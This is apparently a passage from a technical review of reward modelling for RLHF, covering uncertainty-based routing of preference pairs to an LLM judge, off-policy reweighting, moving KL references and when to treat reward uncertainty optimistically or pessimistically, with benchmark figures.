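| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | By uncertainty | At random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
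| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, but choosing pairs by uncertainty still gave higher accuracy than choosing them at random for about the same running time. On RewardBench, sending the judge 24.1% of pairs, chosen by uncertainty, took 540 seconds and gave 90.6% accuracy, while sending it 42.5%, chosen at random, took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%.

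The estimate misses many errors, though. RM-Bench has a hard subset in which the wrong response has the more attractive style. The reward model was right on only 44.9% of these pairs, worse than guessing. Sending 44.1% of all pairs to the judge raised accuracy on the hard subset to 65.3%, compared with 78.9% for the judge alone. The remaining 14-point gap comes from pairs that the method didn't flag as uncertain. An uncertainty penalty would also miss confident errors of this kind, such as a preference for style that the reward model learned from its labels.

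The benefits in policy training were modest. When 18.3% of comparisons went to the judge, the policy's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark was 29.8%, compared with 28.5% for random routing and 28.1% with no judge. Xu and colleagues used the judge's verdicts only to update the policy, but they suggest also adding them to the reward model's training data. This would extend the validated region, so the same kind of judgement would not be needed again.

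### Retraining the reward model as the policy moves

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to get more from existing labels. They train in stages. Before each new stage, they refit the reward model and give every labelled comparison the weight

w = π(y⁺ | x) · π(y⁻ | x) / [π₀(y⁺ | x) · π₀(y⁻ | x)],

where y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected responses, π is the current policy and π₀ the reference policy that wrote them. Comparisons between responses that the current policy favours then count for more. A reward model that can't be accurate everywhere should become more accurate where the policy now is. They also start measuring the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one.

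On Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter policy, three stages raised the win rate against the reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds and judged by a gold model. The method also beat PPO when GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the labels and judged the results (70.4% against 57.0%).

Most of the gain seems to come from moving the KL reference. In a comparison with one seed, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of the time. Moving the reference without refitting the reward model raised this to 67.5%, while the full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Raw weights vary too much to be usable, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which made them almost equal. A pair that had become a million times as likely would get a weight of about 1.014.

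Moving the reference policy has a larger effect than weakening the penalty. When the researchers tuned the ordinary KL coefficient, PPO improved but did not match their method, which moves the reference. This suggests that a KL penalty limits performance partly because it measures distance from a policy that training has already improved on.

No weighting can add information about responses that is missing from the data, such as evidence of a flaw too rare to appear there. Repeated rounds of labelling can supply examples of such a flaw once the policy starts producing them. In the simulations of Wolf and colleagues, overoptimization shrank with each round, but the improvement levelled off after about three. Restarting from the reference policy each round worked best but left the policy less freedom to optimize.

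Asghari and colleagues avoid restarts, which take a lot of compute when new labels arrive often. They penalize distance from a moving average of the policy's own recent weights, so the limit moves with the policy as labels accumulate. Earlier online methods tended to collapse after some training. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal, which made all sampled responses slightly more likely.

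### When to add uncertainty, subtract it or ignore it

Hahami and colleagues' formula raises or lowers a reward by the same amount, depending on one sign. At β = 0.5, the unfamiliar response, with an estimate of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, gets an effective reward of 2.5 if the reward is raised and 0.5 if it is lowered. The familiar response stays at 1.0, so the unfamiliar one ranks above it in the first case and below it in the second. Minimax theory doesn't determine which sign to use, since it permits all of these rules when the data are fixed.

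The right way to treat uncertainty depends mostly on whether more labels will follow. Optimism makes sense when choosing what to label, because a mistaken guess takes only one label to correct. Long optimization against a reward model that will receive no more labels calls for pessimism, since nothing corrects an overestimate and training makes it more common. Uncertainty can reasonably be ignored when labels arrive quickly enough to correct errors, or when optimization is too light to exploit them. In best-of-n sampling, for instance, the plain ensemble mean often did about as well as the cautious rules.

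*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a method for simulated robot arms, switches between these attitudes during training. At first, it plans movements by adding the uncertainty of its reward, physics and value models to the predicted reward. It then collects preferences between movements that look both promising and uncertain. Once the preference budget runs out, it switches to a learned policy that maximizes the average predicted value. On average, the method learned from fewer interactions than planning without the uncertainty bonus. Exploring this way could damage a real robot, but a language model's odd responses can go to labellers without reaching users.

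*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that existing optimistic methods can still waste labels by exploring inefficiently. It proposes targeting uncertainty about the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. The later failure of infomax in the experiments of Dwaracherla and colleagues is consistent with this result.

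A developer can treat uncertainty differently at different stages. Asghari and colleagues choose comparisons by uncertainty but train the policy on a single reward estimate, with no bonus or penalty for uncertainty. The same heads could also supply a penalty for the final policy, after the last labels have arrived, with a separate exploring policy used to collect data. Labellers would still see unfamiliar responses, but the penalty would keep those responses away from users.

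### What developers disclose

The weight averaging described in Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 report leaves no disagreement between reward models to penalize. Asghari and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, ran labelling experiments in conditions fairly close to production. They drew about 200,000 prompts from an internal collection the company routinely uses for post-training, the stage that includes RLHF. However, their labels were simulated, and they deliberately left out details needed to reproduce the work. Neither document describes a released model trained with a penalty on reward uncertainty.
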